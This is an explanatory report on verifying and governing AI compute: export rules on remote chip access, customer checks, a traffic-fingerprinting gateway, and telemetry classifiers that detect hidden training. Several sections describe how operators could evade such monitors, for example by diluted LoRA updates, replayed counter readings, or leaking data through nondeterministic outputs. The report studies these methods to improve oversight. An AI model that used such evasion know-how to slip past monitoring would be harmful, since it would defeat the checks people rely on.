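| INTELLECT-1 | 10 billion parameters | Many, worldwide | Internet |
| Covenant-72B, March 2026 | 72 billion | Many, open to anyone | Ordinary internet |
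| Google's Decoupled DiLoCo, April 2026 | 12 billion | Four US regions | 2–5 gigabits per second |
| Epoch AI's 10-gigawatt plan (on paper) | 72 trillion | 23 across the eastern US | 6 million gigabits per second |

*Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) presents Google's method as a way to train across distant data centres and continue when hardware fails. According to NeuronFeed's *Google DeepMind unveils Decoupled DiLoCo for distributed AI training*, the method needs 0.84 gigabits per second of bandwidth for eight data centres, compared with 198 for conventional training.

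Large companies can also afford to pay for the cables needed to keep using the conventional method. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* models a training run across 23 sites joined by 4,800 km of dedicated fibre. The network would cost about $410 million, less than 1 percent of what it would cost to build the data centres. Google had already split the training of Gemini 2.5 across nearby buildings, and Nvidia had tested training a 340-billion-parameter model at two sites 1,000 km apart. A regulator can manage these projects because each site is large enough to find and its owner knows what it is connected to.

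Training runs over the internet are harder to observe than those in data centres, but much smaller. As of December 2025, the largest had used between 6 × 10²² and 6 × 10²³ FLOP, about a thousandth of the compute used to train leading models such as xAI's Grok 4. *Covenant-72B (2026)* later reported a larger run that produced a model comparable in performance to some trained in ordinary data centres. Assuming six FLOP per parameter per token, a 72-billion-parameter model would need to train on about 23 trillion tokens to reach the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, and on more than 1,000 trillion to match Grok 4's training compute.

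The compute used to train models over the internet has grown about 20-fold a year, against fivefold for leading models. If both trends continued, internet training would catch up in about five and a half years. Epoch AI doubts that this will happen by 2030, because volunteers and small companies would struggle to assemble enough chips. But a network with the peak computing power of Folding@home, a volunteer project that simulates proteins, could do about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days, which would cross the EU threshold without any large data centre.

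A well-funded developer trying to avoid detection could use the same methods with better hardware. It could, for example, use eight sites with 1,250 H100s each, and each site would draw about 1.6 megawatts. At 40 percent utilisation, a single cluster of 10,000 H100s would reach 10²⁶ FLOP in just under ten months. If the penalty measured for eight sites still applied at this size, the separate sites would need about 14 months to get the same result. The penalty could be larger, since nobody has published a run of that size with these methods. Satellites would probably miss all eight sites.

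Inspectors could make this harder by limiting the connection between groups of chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests giving, say, 128 chips fast links to each other but an outside connection only fast enough to send answers to users. The limit would have to be very strict. If each chip generates 2,000 tokens per second, 128 chips need about 4 megabits per second for the tokens alone. But chatbot services often wrap each token in some 200 bytes of formatting, which raises the total to about 400 megabits per second. That is several times a home upload speed, and enough for some of the training methods the limit is meant to prevent.

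### Recording traffic at the cluster's edge

A regulator could have a device record the traffic instead of limiting it. In *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) propose a "Secure Gateway Device" for every cable between a cluster and the outside world. They designed it for agreements between governments that distrust each other.

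The device would compute hashes of all the data passing through it. A hash is a short digital fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the data but doesn't reveal its contents. The inspector would receive only the hashes, and the operator would keep the data. Later, the inspector would pick hashes at random, and the operator would have to send the matching data to a secure facility, which would rerun the computation and check that it produces the recorded output. About 3,200 such checks would give a 96 percent chance of catching an operator that had misreported 0.1 percent of its records.

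An operator might try to hide messages in the traffic, for example in the timing of data packets or in unused parts of their address labels. To prevent this, the device sends packets on a fixed schedule and overwrites the parts of the label that a sender could choose freely. Both sides contribute to any random numbers the device needs, so neither can hide a message in them.

Optical splitters, which divide the light in a fibre between two cables, let the operator and the inspector each watch what the other's equipment sends, so neither has to trust a processor supplied by the other. The operator can confirm that only hashes reach the inspector, and the inspector can confirm that the operator hasn't changed them.

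Both sides do have to trust the arrangements around the device. Someone must physically monitor the building for other connections, such as a hidden radio or a signal sent through the power line. The operator has to store its traffic for as long as the agreement requires. Both sides also need to accept the facility that reruns the work, which the proposal leaves to other researchers.

The largest gap is in the model's answers. Rerunning a model doesn't always give the same output, so the check has to tolerate small differences, and an operator could hide information in those differences. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a cluster of 200,000 chips could leak 40 megabits per second this way in the worst case, enough to smuggle out a one-terabyte model in under three days. They think more predictable software could close most of this gap.

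The device also wouldn't stop a secret job from running inside the cluster. It would make the results harder to get out, but it wouldn't limit hidden messages coming in. Nobody has built one yet. The researchers' software simulation handled about 39 megabits per second, while a typical data-centre connection carries 100 gigabits per second. Similar equipment already works at that higher speed. The researchers expect a demonstration to cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months.

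Despite its gaps, the device could provide the best evidence of whether two data centres are linked. Google's four-region training run needed gigabits per second between sites, and an operator would struggle to disguise that much traffic as answers to users.

### Tracking chips or searching for buildings

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* favours tracking chips over searching for secret data centres. Its main reasons are that distributed training lets many sites act as one, that hidden sites may be hard to find, and that few companies make the chips. It still recommends monitoring data centres, but as the less reliable method. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, likewise rely on a worldwide chip registry and checks on buyers.

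Koopmanschap and Barten reach a similar view by asking which method fails first as the amount of computing needed for a dangerous model falls. A registry can track each chip from the factory, so it works about as well for a cluster of 100 chips as for one of 100,000. Searching gets harder as clusters shrink, because more ordinary buildings look like the ones that house them. They still don't conclude that researchers should concentrate on searching, since progress may be easier elsewhere.

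The case for tracking is strong for chips not yet made but weaker for those already sold. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that around a million sold chips can't be traced to an owner, and a new registry would miss them unless their owners came forward. A government would have to look for these chips when an agreement began, and would be most likely to find those in large clusters.

Searching for clusters can also help check whether the registry is complete. If a satellite image shows cooling towers for 10 megawatts at an address with no registered chips, an inspector has a reason to visit. The building may turn out to be a cryptocurrency mine, since the US government has identified 137 of them in the United States. At 1 megawatt, the search would turn up too many hotels and supermarkets to visit, so the inspector would need a sales record or an informant to know where to start.

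## Knowing who rents computing power

Data centre operators bill every customer, so they have information about who rents their chips that satellite images don't show. Since November 2026, American export rules have relied on what operators, including foreign ones, know about their customers. How much they know depends on what they rent out and whether the paying company is the one using the chips.

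### What the provider knows

| What the customer rents | What the provider usually knows about its use |
|---|---|
| Space and power for the customer's own chips | Power drawn |
| Bare servers | Number and type of chips, hours, volume of network traffic |
| Virtual machines, which are shares of a server | The same, and often how busy the processors are |
| A managed training service | Size and length of each job, often the type of model |
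| Access to a finished model | Every request and answer, unless the provider has agreed not to keep them |

Large AI developers usually rent bare servers, or something close to them, because they want control of their own software. Providers therefore know less about these jobs, which matter most to regulators, than about other jobs. They do keep good records of who rented what, because they need them for billing. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), by Lennart Heim and colleagues, rates this record-keeping as highly feasible and identity checks on large customers as likely feasible. According to the paper, providers could not check a customer's code or data without looking at them.

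Resale removes much of this knowledge, because the data centre's records show only the intermediary. An intermediary can also use the chips to train a model for its client and deliver only the finished model, so the client never logs in to the data centre.

Until recently, Chinese companies had little reason to hide behind intermediaries. Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis said in January 2025 that ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, was a top customer of Oracle, Google and several other cloud companies (ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION*). A provider could identify such a customer from the contract. Now that large rentals need a licence, some customers will have a reason to rent under another name.

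### The November 2026 rule

BIS released "Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors" on 16 November 2026. The Federal Register published it three days later as document 2026-23529, the number listed in PolicyRisk's *Three Chinese Chipmakers Lose Their Special U.S. Export Privileges* (2026). It is an interim final rule, which means that it took effect at once although BIS is still accepting comments. Its main control is a new section of the export regulations, § 744.24. To find out whether they need a licence under it, a chip seller or data-centre operator has to work through five questions:

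1. **Are the chips covered, and are they abroad?** The control applies to advanced data-centre chips, the servers that contain them, and related software and technology, in any foreign country.
2. **Who gets the computing power?** The rule covers companies based in Macau or in any of 22 countries under a US arms embargo, including China, Russia and Iran. It also covers companies whose ultimate parent is based there.
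3. **How much do they get?** The limit is 12 million TPP, or about 757 H100s, at one data centre or across linked ones.
4. **Do they get it through someone else?** Access through an intermediary counts. So does computing power for a customer from an unrestricted country that trains or supplies models for a user in a restricted one, as A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) explains.
5. **Does the seller or operator have "knowledge" of this?** Under the export regulations, being aware of a high probability is enough.

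A seller or operator whose answers meet all five conditions needs a licence. BIS decides applications case by case, and the usual licence exceptions don't apply.

The limit applies to the combined computing power rented by all restricted companies at a data centre. Ten unrelated Chinese start-ups renting 80 H100s each would use 12.7 million TPP in total, so their provider would need a licence even though none of them is a large customer. A provider that wants to stay under the limit therefore has to check the ownership of small customers too. This makes the rule much more demanding than the proposal in *Governing Through the Cloud*, which was meant to cover only the few companies able to develop or deploy the most advanced models.

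The rule takes its ultimate-parent test from the October 2023 chip controls. Exporters were unsure whether that test still applied after the government decided not to enforce the AI Diffusion Rule. On 31 May 2026 BIS confirmed that it did, and that it covered Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau Headquartered* (2026).

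Under the new rule, BIS also expects providers to look for "any direct or indirect ownership or control" from the restricted countries, as quoted in Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney's *Your Cloud Just Became A Border Crossing* (2026). This is wider than the parent test. If a Chinese fund owns 30 percent of a Singapore company and Singaporeans own the rest, the provider should discover the fund's stake, but the company may have no Chinese parent and so may not count towards the limit. Lawyers disagree on the rule's scope. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) describes the rule as covering companies owned or controlled from a restricted country, while most other firms mention only headquarters and ultimate parents. BIS could settle this by stating what percentage of ownership matters.

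### Sellers, operators and the 90 days

When a chip seller's customer is a foreign data centre, BIS now expects the seller to obtain information about the data centre's own know-your-customer (KYC) checks, keep it, and produce it on request. If the data centre will not or cannot answer, BIS presumes that the seller has "knowledge" of a forbidden use unless the seller resolves the doubt before shipping. This is the best-designed part of the rule, because a seller can no longer protect itself by not asking. The requirement has less effect on an operator that already has all the chips it wants.

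The obligations continue after delivery. If an operator installs chips for local customers and later rents them to Chinese companies above the limit, BIS treats the change as a transfer that needs a licence. WilmerHale notes that this applies even to an operator that did not help import the chips, and that American operators abroad have no exemption. Sellers that ship without a licence must warn the recipient about this rule.

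Data centres that were already providing a "significant" amount of computing power to restricted companies have until 17 February 2027, 90 days from 19 November, to obtain a licence to continue. The rule doesn't define "significant", but A&O Shearman thinks it reasonable to expect that anything above 12 million TPP qualifies. It isn't clear whether smaller services also qualify, or whether an operator that applies on time may continue if BIS hasn't decided by the deadline.

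Exporting chips to a data centre below 12 million TPP can still require a licence. BIS says an older section of the regulations already required one when a restricted company remotely uses more than half of the data centre's computing power. On that reading, exporting chips to a site with 300 H100s that was built to rent 200 of them to one Chinese company required a licence from the start. BIS wants companies that broke this requirement to report themselves.

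The separate licence requirement for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil applies to chips sent there, whatever their use. When deciding applications, BIS will consider how effective the country's export controls are and how well it cooperates on enforcement. American companies' sites are exempted through monthly reports, which must name every party to the sale and its ultimate parent, any additional end users, the product, its TPP, the quantity and the date, according to National Law Review. An American company's data centre in Malaysia can therefore receive chips without a licence under this part of the rule, but the company still needs one to rent 800 H100s to Chinese customers.

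The remote-access control exempts one type of work. A data centre may provide any amount of computing power for a "commercial recommender system", such as the software that chooses which products an online shop displays, if the seller reports the arrangement to BIS. The system must do nothing else, and it can't include a model that generates text, images, audio, video or software. A Chinese retailer that added a shopping chatbot on the same chips would lose the exemption. The provider couldn't discover this from the retailer's ownership records and would have to know what the chips were running.

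The rule also leaves out data centres in the United States, because chips installed there have not been exported. National Law Review concludes that the text doesn't cover computing power rented from them. A Chinese company can therefore rent 10,000 H100s in Virginia without a licence under § 744.24, while its provider in Malaysia needs a licence for 800. Closing that gap would probably require the Remote Access Security Act or a similar law.

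### Checking one customer

Suppose a Singapore company asks to rent 350 H100s for a year from a provider in Malaysia. Avellar and Grunewald describe most of the steps in a thorough check, though they wrote for chip exporters and before BIS issued the rule.

To verify a company's identity, the provider first collects its legal name, registration number, address and directors' names, and compares them with the official business register, since the company could have forged its documents. The provider then searches for these names on the US government's lists of restricted parties, including the Entity List and the Treasury's sanctions lists. Software can search the lists in seconds, but they won't include a company founded last month to get around the rules.

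Checking ownership takes longer because the provider has to trace shareholdings upwards, company by company, to the ultimate parent. Commercial services such as WireScreen make this easier by combining corporate records, but they can miss an owner whose country publishes few of them. Even knowing exactly who owns a company now may not be enough. Megaspeed passed Nvidia's check for Chinese shareholders despite its Chinese origins. A provider should therefore also ask who used to own the company and where its managers came from.

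The provider can use payment to check both answers. At $2 per chip per hour, the year's rental would cost about $6 million. A young company with little capital should be able to explain where that money comes from, and the provider should find out whose bank account sends it. If the account belongs to an unrelated firm in Shenzhen, that firm may be the real customer.

Finally, the provider asks what the customer will do with the chips and compares the answer with the customer's accounts, website and other public records. It also has to ask whether the customer will resell access or train models for someone else, because either could amount to indirect access. Avellar and Grunewald consider it weak evidence that a stated use matches the customer's line of business, since a front company can call itself an AI start-up.

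Some answers should stop the sale until the customer explains them:

- The customer won't identify its owners or, if it is a reseller, its own customers.
- The order is far too large for the customer's business.
- The requested equipment doesn't suit the stated purpose or location.
- An unrelated company is paying.
- The customer plans to train models for a company based in China or another embargoed country.

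In May 2025, BIS called that last case a red flag because the models could serve weapons programmes or military intelligence, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* (2025). The ban on deliberately avoiding answers also covers telling sales staff to discourage customers from discussing how they will use the product.

A check made before a sale becomes outdated if the customer later changes owners or starts subletting the chips. Avellar and Grunewald rate thorough KYC checks as medium in effectiveness and say that they can't serve as continuous monitoring. They suggest that accredited auditors review the checks, and that BIS compare the reports it receives with shipping records to find customers that sellers left out. Providers could also repeat the check whenever a customer expands its order, which would add little work because they have to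 draw up a new contract anyway.

### Adding up a customer's computing

To measure a customer's total computing, and not just its capacity, a regulator can apply the formula for training compute to everything the customer rents:

total compute (FLOP) = peak FLOP per second × utilisation × active seconds × number of chips

The provider's billing records show how many chips a customer rented and for how long. Some providers can also measure utilisation or estimate it from power use, while others would have to assume a standard figure. A regulator could instead ask for chip-hours and assume a utilisation figure itself, which would at least be the same for every provider.

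The formula works only if someone has all the records. Suppose the Singapore company turns out to belong to a company in Shanghai, which has two other subsidiaries that also rent chips for a year. At 40 percent utilisation, the providers' records would show:

| Provider's location | Customer on the contract | H100s | TPP | FLOP in a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malaysia | Singapore subsidiary | 350 | 5.5 million | 4.4 × 10²⁴ |
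| Japan | Japanese subsidiary | 300 | 4.7 million | 3.7 × 10²⁴ |
| Norway | British subsidiary | 250 | 4.0 million | 3.1 × 10²⁴ |
| **Total** | **Shanghai parent** | **900** | **14.2 million** | **1.1 × 10²⁵** |

Each provider could trace its customer to Shanghai and still lawfully accept the order, because none of them supplies more than the limit of 12 million TPP. Together, the three have given the parent company more than that limit, and enough computing power to train a model above the EU's 10²⁵ FLOP threshold within a year.

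The providers probably need licences if the subsidiaries share one training run, because the sites would then count as linked. If each subsidiary trains its own model, the limit applies to each site separately, so a Chinese company with enough providers could rent several times the limit. To limit what each company can use, a rule would have to count the total used by the parent company and all its subsidiaries, wherever the chips are.

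### Sharing records between providers

Counting by parent company requires providers to pool their records. Avellar and Grunewald propose an information-sharing platform modelled on one that American banks use. Under section 314(b) of the USA PATRIOT Act, banks can tell each other about suspected money laundering without being sued, if they follow the act's conditions.

For computing power, each provider could report the customer's ultimate parent, the type and number of chips, and the contract's start and end dates. The platform would add up the entries and send an alert when a parent's total passed 12 million TPP. It would have to match customers by parent, because the three subsidiaries in the example have different names. Avellar and Grunewald suggest that providers report customers' total compute twice a year, but a report at the start of each contract would be more useful, because a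 training run can start and finish between twice-yearly reports. DeepSeek's main training run for V3 took only about 54 days.

The platform would hold commercially sensitive information. Cloud companies compete for the same customers and would rather not tell each other who those customers are. A developer that suddenly rents ten times as many chips is probably about to train a new model, which its rivals would want to know. An independent operator could reduce the risk of exposing this information by collecting the entries and disclosing only the totals above the limit.

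Replacing company names with hashes would add little protection. Company registration numbers are often public, so anyone with access to the entries could hash every number in a country's register and look for matches. Cryptographic methods can compare lists and reveal only the matching entries, but they would make the platform more complicated to build and audit.

Privacy law is another obstacle. The software industry group SIIA (2024) objected to BIS's 2024 proposal on cloud customers because the Stored Communications Act generally bars cloud providers from disclosing customer records without legal process. The proposed reports would have included the customer's name, address, telephone number and source of payment. The act is less strict about giving such records to private companies, so a platform run by the industry would face fewer difficulties than one run by BIS. But the platform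 would be of little use for enforcement unless BIS eventually received the alerts, and Congress might have to write an exception for them.

*Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) cites an argument by the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, that KYC rules for cloud providers are incompatible with privacy rules. *Governing Through the Cloud* answers that laws such as the EU's General Data Protection Regulation mainly protect individuals and place fewer restrictions on data about companies. This is a good answer for totals of chips and hours, but it is less convincing for ownership checks, which collect the names of directors and shareholders and which the November rule requires for many more companies than the paper assumes.

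Customers could also avoid the platform by choosing providers that don't report to it. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* points out that a customer turned away by one provider can split its work among others or move to another jurisdiction. BIS could let only participating providers buy more American chips, which would bring in most large providers but not those that use Chinese chips.

### Objections to the rule

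The legal objection is stronger than BIS's announcement suggests. BIS advised in January 2009, and again in 2014, that export rules don't cover cloud computing, according to Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). In October 2023, BIS wrote that it was concerned about China's use of rented computing power and still considering how to respond. BIS would hardly have written that if its rules already covered the practice, as Mondaq's *Throwing Away The Toaster* (2025) argues.

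Greenberg Traurig's *BIS Interim Final Rule Targets Remote Access To Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) reports that BIS calls the new control a logical extension of the old ones. BIS's best argument is that the licence is for the chips and not for the cloud service. BIS has long controlled exports according to what the buyer will do with the goods, and its definition of a transfer within a foreign country already included a change of use. This argument is strong for new shipments, weaker for chips that a foreign company lawfully bought years ago, and weakest for BIS's claim that renting most of a data centre to a Chinese company has required a licence since 2023. The National Law Review article that set out the hardware limits mocks that claim as retroactive, with some justification.

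Sellers and providers also object to the work these checks require. A chip seller has to collect the customer checks of another company, which may have hundreds of customers and several resellers. BIS's May 2025 guidance directed exporters' attention to data centres above 10 megawatts, whereas customers can now reach the limit of 758 H100s with about one megawatt. *Governing Through the Cloud* argues that banks manage similar checks, and that far fewer companies can supply computing power on a large scale than run banks. But a limit this low also affects small cloud companies with no compliance department. BIS could help them by publishing a standard form that a provider could fill in once and send to every seller.

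Enforcement abroad is the hardest problem, because BIS can't compel a foreign company to hand over its records. It can put the company on the Entity List or temporarily ban exports to it, and the Commerce Department may restrict imports from countries that tolerate evasion, according to Asianet Newsable's *US Tightens Restrictions On Remote Access To Advanced AI Computing Power*. These threats should work on a cloud company that wants Nvidia's next generation of chips, but they matter much less to a shell company that plans to rent out one cluster for two years and then close.

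BIS also needs people to read what it collects. The administration has requested $450 million for the bureau for the 2027 financial year, but Avellar and Grunewald think this would not fully close its resource gap even if Congress approved the request.

### Compliance so far

On 5 December 2026 the rule was 16 days old, and existing providers still had more than ten weeks to obtain licences. Nvidia had given the clearest response, promising to apply the rule worldwide and telling server makers to halt shipments to four Southeast Asian countries. A halt prevents new violations but doesn't show whether sellers can tell a lawful data centre from an unlawful one.

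Earlier KYC conditions provide little evidence either. By February 2026 the administration was imposing many of the Diffusion Rule's customer checks on individual countries and projects, according to Morgan Lewis' *Key US Export Controls Considerations for Global Data Center Projects* (2026). The H200 rule requires Chinese buyers to have "rigorous" KYC procedures (Federal Register, 2026), but these have hardly been used because few if any of the chips were delivered.

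BIS is accepting comments until mid-January 2027 and could still define "significant" before the February deadline. It generally keeps licence applications confidential, so outsiders may not learn how many data centres applied or how many dropped their Chinese customers instead.

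## Working out what the chips were used for

A provider can know who its customer is without knowing what the customer's chips are doing. Some rules depend on how the chips are used. The EU's threshold applies to training, for example, and the recommender exemption in the November 2026 rule covers only one kind of job. Evidence of use can come from measurements taken while the job runs, from the developer's records afterwards, or from the finished model if the developer publishes it.

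### Signals from a running job

| Signal | Who can see it | What it suggests | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of chips and hours | Provider, from its bills | The most computing the customer could have done | Idle chips count the same as busy ones |
| Power | Provider, from chip counters or a meter | How hard the chips are working | Scientific computing and cryptocurrency mining also use a lot |
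| Network traffic between chips | Data-centre operator, from its switches | Training chips exchange results after each batch | A large model answering users also runs on several chips at once |
| Memory use | Anyone who can read the chip's counters | Training stores extra numbers for each parameter | A program can reserve memory it doesn't need |
| Number format | Anyone who can run detailed monitoring tools | AI often uses shorter numbers than other computing | Developers also train with 8-bit numbers |
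| Changes to the model in memory | Software with access to the memory | Training changes the parameters, while answering users doesn't | The monitor could expose the model |

The last signal is the most direct, but *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimates that a monitor for it could take up to three years to develop.

Billing records are enough to set a rough upper limit on how much computation a customer has used. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes a proposal by Egan and Heim in which providers add up each customer's chip-hours and set warnings at fractions of a legal threshold, without seeing the customer's data or code. An H100 at 40 percent utilisation does about 1.4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP in an hour, so a customer would need about 7 million H100-hours to reach the EU's 10²⁵ FLOP threshold. A provider could start asking the customer questions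 at half that, 3.5 million hours. But a company that used those hours to answer users' questions would set off the same warning, so a rule about training needs some way to distinguish training from that use.

### Telling training from use

To train a model on a batch of text, a chip runs the text through the model (the forward pass), works out how each parameter contributed to the errors (the backward pass), and then changes the parameters (the optimiser update). A chip used to answer users' queries does only the forward pass. The backward pass takes about twice as much arithmetic as the forward pass, and it is hard to do that much extra work without using extra energy.

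Two experiments tested whether this difference is visible from outside the program. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) read nine counters that Nvidia chips already have, including power, temperature, memory use and clock speed. Reading them doesn't noticeably slow the job, whereas a more detailed monitoring tool made jobs take at least 13 times as long. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a probe around a chip's power cables. Both teams then trained a classifier, a program that learns from labelled examples, to recognise training.

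| | Rahman and Tajdari | Gargiulo and Kulp |
|---|---|---|
| Readings per second | 1 from each counter | 10 million |
| Hardware | Nine Nvidia models, up to eight chips together | One H200 |
| Recordings | 1,404 runs, including 421 of disguised training | 930 ordinary, 680 of disguised training |
| Overall accuracy | 98.2% (training or not) | 97% (training, inference or non-AI), without disguises |
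| Hardest disguises, if new to the classifier | 43–87% | 48–88%, or at least 98% with an extra rule |

A classifier that is 98 percent accurate can still produce mostly false alarms when training is rare. The counter-based classifier recognised 98.9 percent of training runs but also flagged about 3 percent of other jobs. If a provider ran 10,000 jobs and 100 of them were training, the classifier would flag 99 training jobs and about 300 others. The provider could require stronger evidence before flagging a job, but it would then miss more training.

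The classifier also has to be trained on the right kind of chip. Classifiers trained on one data-centre chip were usually more than 90 percent accurate on another, but those trained on gaming or laptop chips were often wrong more than half the time on data-centre chips.

### Disguises and false readings

Rahman and Tajdari invented disguises and improved the classifier over five rounds, ending up with 20 types of disguise, such as slowing the chip down, reserving unnecessary memory and imitating cryptocurrency mining. To test the classifier on unfamiliar disguises, they left each type in turn out of the training examples and then tested the classifier on it. Average accuracy was 92.2 percent, but detection fell below 90 percent for five of the 20 types.

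The disguise that was hardest to detect in both experiments used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains a small add-on and leaves the rest of the model unchanged. The developer makes brief LoRA updates between long stretches of ordinary inference. Gargiulo and Kulp found that the optimiser update still causes a short, deep dip in power, because the chip is waiting for its memory. A rule based on this dip raised the detection rate for the disguise to at least 98 percent.

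LoRA is suited to adjusting an existing model. A developer training a new model from scratch normally has to update all the parameters, and the power probe caught at least 99 percent of the other three disguises that Gargiulo and Kulp tried. All four disguises also cut training speed, by 28 to 69 percent. With a 69 percent cut, DeepSeek-V3's 54-day run would have taken almost six months.

False readings are a more serious problem than disguises. Software reads a chip's counters, so an operator who controls that software could run a forbidden job while replaying the readings from a permitted one. Improving the classifier would not help. Rahman and Tajdari assume that a cloud customer doesn't control the server's operating system, but large developers usually rent bare servers, where they often do. For those customers, a provider would do better to rely on its own power meters.

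An auditor's probe is harder to fool, but someone has to install it, protect it from tampering and probably watch the site continuously. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) explores what an inspector could learn without trusting the server or the chip. The method times small computing and memory tasks, which take longer on a busy chip. The timings could show that a supposedly idle chip was working, but they are weaker evidence of what it was working on.

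Energy readings may not be accurate enough for total energy use to serve as a simpler check. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) notes that Nvidia's documentation gives an accuracy of 5 percent for power readings on two old generations of chips, and no figure for the energy counter on the A100's processor. If every counter in a 10,000-chip cluster read 5 percent low, the unrecorded power could run about 500 more chips.

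Checking a declared job may be more practical than identifying an unknown one, because the operator has already said what the job is. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) takes this approach with measurements from an H200, and cites a set of recordings with bursts of training hidden in jobs declared as inference. All this work used single chips or small groups, so a regulator would still need a trial on a cluster of thousands of chips.

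### Reinforcement learning

Developers train reasoning models partly by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a problem many times, a program or another model grades the attempts, and the developer adjusts the parameters to make the better attempts more likely. Generating the attempts involves the same computation as answering users.

Generation can also take most of the chips' time. Generating a token takes about two FLOP per parameter and training on it takes six, but memory speed makes generation less efficient. If generation ran at 5 percent of peak speed and training at 40 percent, generation would use almost three-quarters of the chip-hours. A developer can run generation on separate chips, even in another data centre. Those chips would never run a backward pass, so a classifier would correctly label their work as inference even though they were helping to train a model.

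When reinforcement learning runs on a single group of chips, its pattern of long generation and short updates looks rather like diluted LoRA, so a monitor could mistake an honest developer for one that is hiding something. Neither experiment lists reinforcement learning among its types of training, so nobody can infer an error rate for it from their results.

An inspector could check whether new versions of the model keep arriving at the generating chips, since a chatbot's parameters don't usually change every few minutes. But a rule can avoid much of the problem by counting all the computing used to make a model, including the attempts. The AI Act's recitals already take this approach to synthetic training data. The developer would have to supply the figure, because a provider that sees only chip-hours can't separate attempts from answers to customers.

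### Encryption and privacy

Nvidia's data-centre chips since the H100 can encrypt a customer's job so that the provider can't read the model or its data. This protects customers from a dishonest provider, but it also prevents the provider from checking code or watching the parameters change. Encryption doesn't hide how long the chips run or how much current they draw, so power measurements should still work.

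Those measurements can also expose secrets. Gargiulo and Kulp cite attacks that used physical signals to recover the design and weights of neural networks. A regulator could reduce this risk by requiring a meter that takes fewer readings and reports only the type of job. Gargiulo and Kulp's classifier worked almost as well with one reading in 256, or about 39,000 a second. Outside experts would need to test how much such a meter still revealed.

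### Checking a training run from saved snapshots

In his 2023 paper "What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?", Yonadav Shavit, then at Harvard, proposed a way to check training after it had finished. Firmware on each chip would occasionally save a record of the parameters in the chip's memory. The developer would keep a transcript of every training run, with the data, the settings and regular snapshots of the model. Governments would also track chip sales so that nobody could build up a large secret stock.

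An inspector would take the record from a chip and ask the developer which training run it came from. If the record matched none of the declared runs, the developer would have to explain what the chip had been doing. The inspector would also test the transcript by starting from one snapshot, repeating the training up to the next, and comparing the result with that next snapshot.

Arcee's Trinity Large, trained for 33 days on 2,048 chips, illustrates how much computing and storage such checks could need. If Arcee had saved 1,000 snapshots during training, they would have divided the run into segments of about 48 minutes. By the sampling formula used for missing chips, an inspector who repeats 29 random segments has a 95 percent chance of catching a developer that falsified a tenth of them. This would take 23 hours on the same cluster, or about 3 percent of the original computing. The model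 has 400 billion parameters, so at 16 bits each, 1,000 snapshots would take up 800 terabytes. To resume training, the inspector would also need the optimiser's records, which can be larger than the model.

The repeated segment may not match the original exactly. Computers round the result of each addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, starting with 100 million, adding 1 and then subtracting 100 million gives 0, but subtracting 100 million first and then adding 1 gives 1. Thousands of processors working in parallel may not add their numbers in the same order every time. NVIDIA (2026) says identical results from repeated runs are harder to guarantee than they may seem.

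*How a bug of AI hardware may become a feature* tested models on dozens of combinations of hardware and software. Nearly every combination reproduced its own results exactly, and the differences between combinations were consistent. An inspector who copied the declared setup could therefore expect an exact match, and a mismatch might reveal that the developer had used something else. But these tests covered inference. Training on thousands of chips involves many more sums whose order can change, which may make exact matches harder to get.

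Later in 2023, Shavit worked with Dami Choi and David Duvenaud on a check of the transcript that needs less computation. A model tends to be better at predicting text it has recently trained on than similar text it hasn't seen, so an inspector can test whether a snapshot shows this effect for the data the developer declared. The proposed gateway for recording cluster traffic also relies on repeating samples of the work. No developer appears to have had a leading model's training run checked in this kind of way. The inspector would need the developer's data, code and model, which are the developer's most valuable secrets, so the two sides would first have to agree on a secure place for the check.

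### Traces of the chip in a published model

Developers often don't disclose which chips they used to train their models. Hugging Face's *AI Hardware Choices are Highly Variable and Sparsely Disclosed* looked at the 4,000 most-downloaded models on the company's site and found no public sign of the training chips for more than 40 percent. On 12 November 2026, Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher who leads a group called Unemployment Labs, published a method that can sometimes identify the type of chip used for training from the model file.

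The method uses the numbers a model starts with. Before training, software fills the model with random-looking values, generated from a number called the seed. The same seed always gives the same values. A GPU divides this job among many workers, called threads, and each produces its own sequence. The workers fill the positions in turn, so the layout depends on how many there are. In this toy example, A1 is worker A's first number and A2 its second:

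| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three workers | A1 | B1 | C1 | A2 | B2 | C2 | A3 | B3 |
| Four workers | A1 | B1 | C1 | D1 | A2 | B2 | C2 | D2 |

Both rows use the same seed, but the layouts differ from the fourth position on. Anyone who finds A1 and A2 three places apart can tell that there were three workers.

On a real chip, the number of workers depends on the number of processor units. An H100 has 132, a B200 or B300 has 148, and a GB200 or GB300 has 152. Each unit runs up to 2,048 threads, according to Tom's Hardware's *Researchers allege DeepSeek, Kimi, and other Chinese AI models were trained*, so an H100 has 270,336 workers and a B200 has 303,104.

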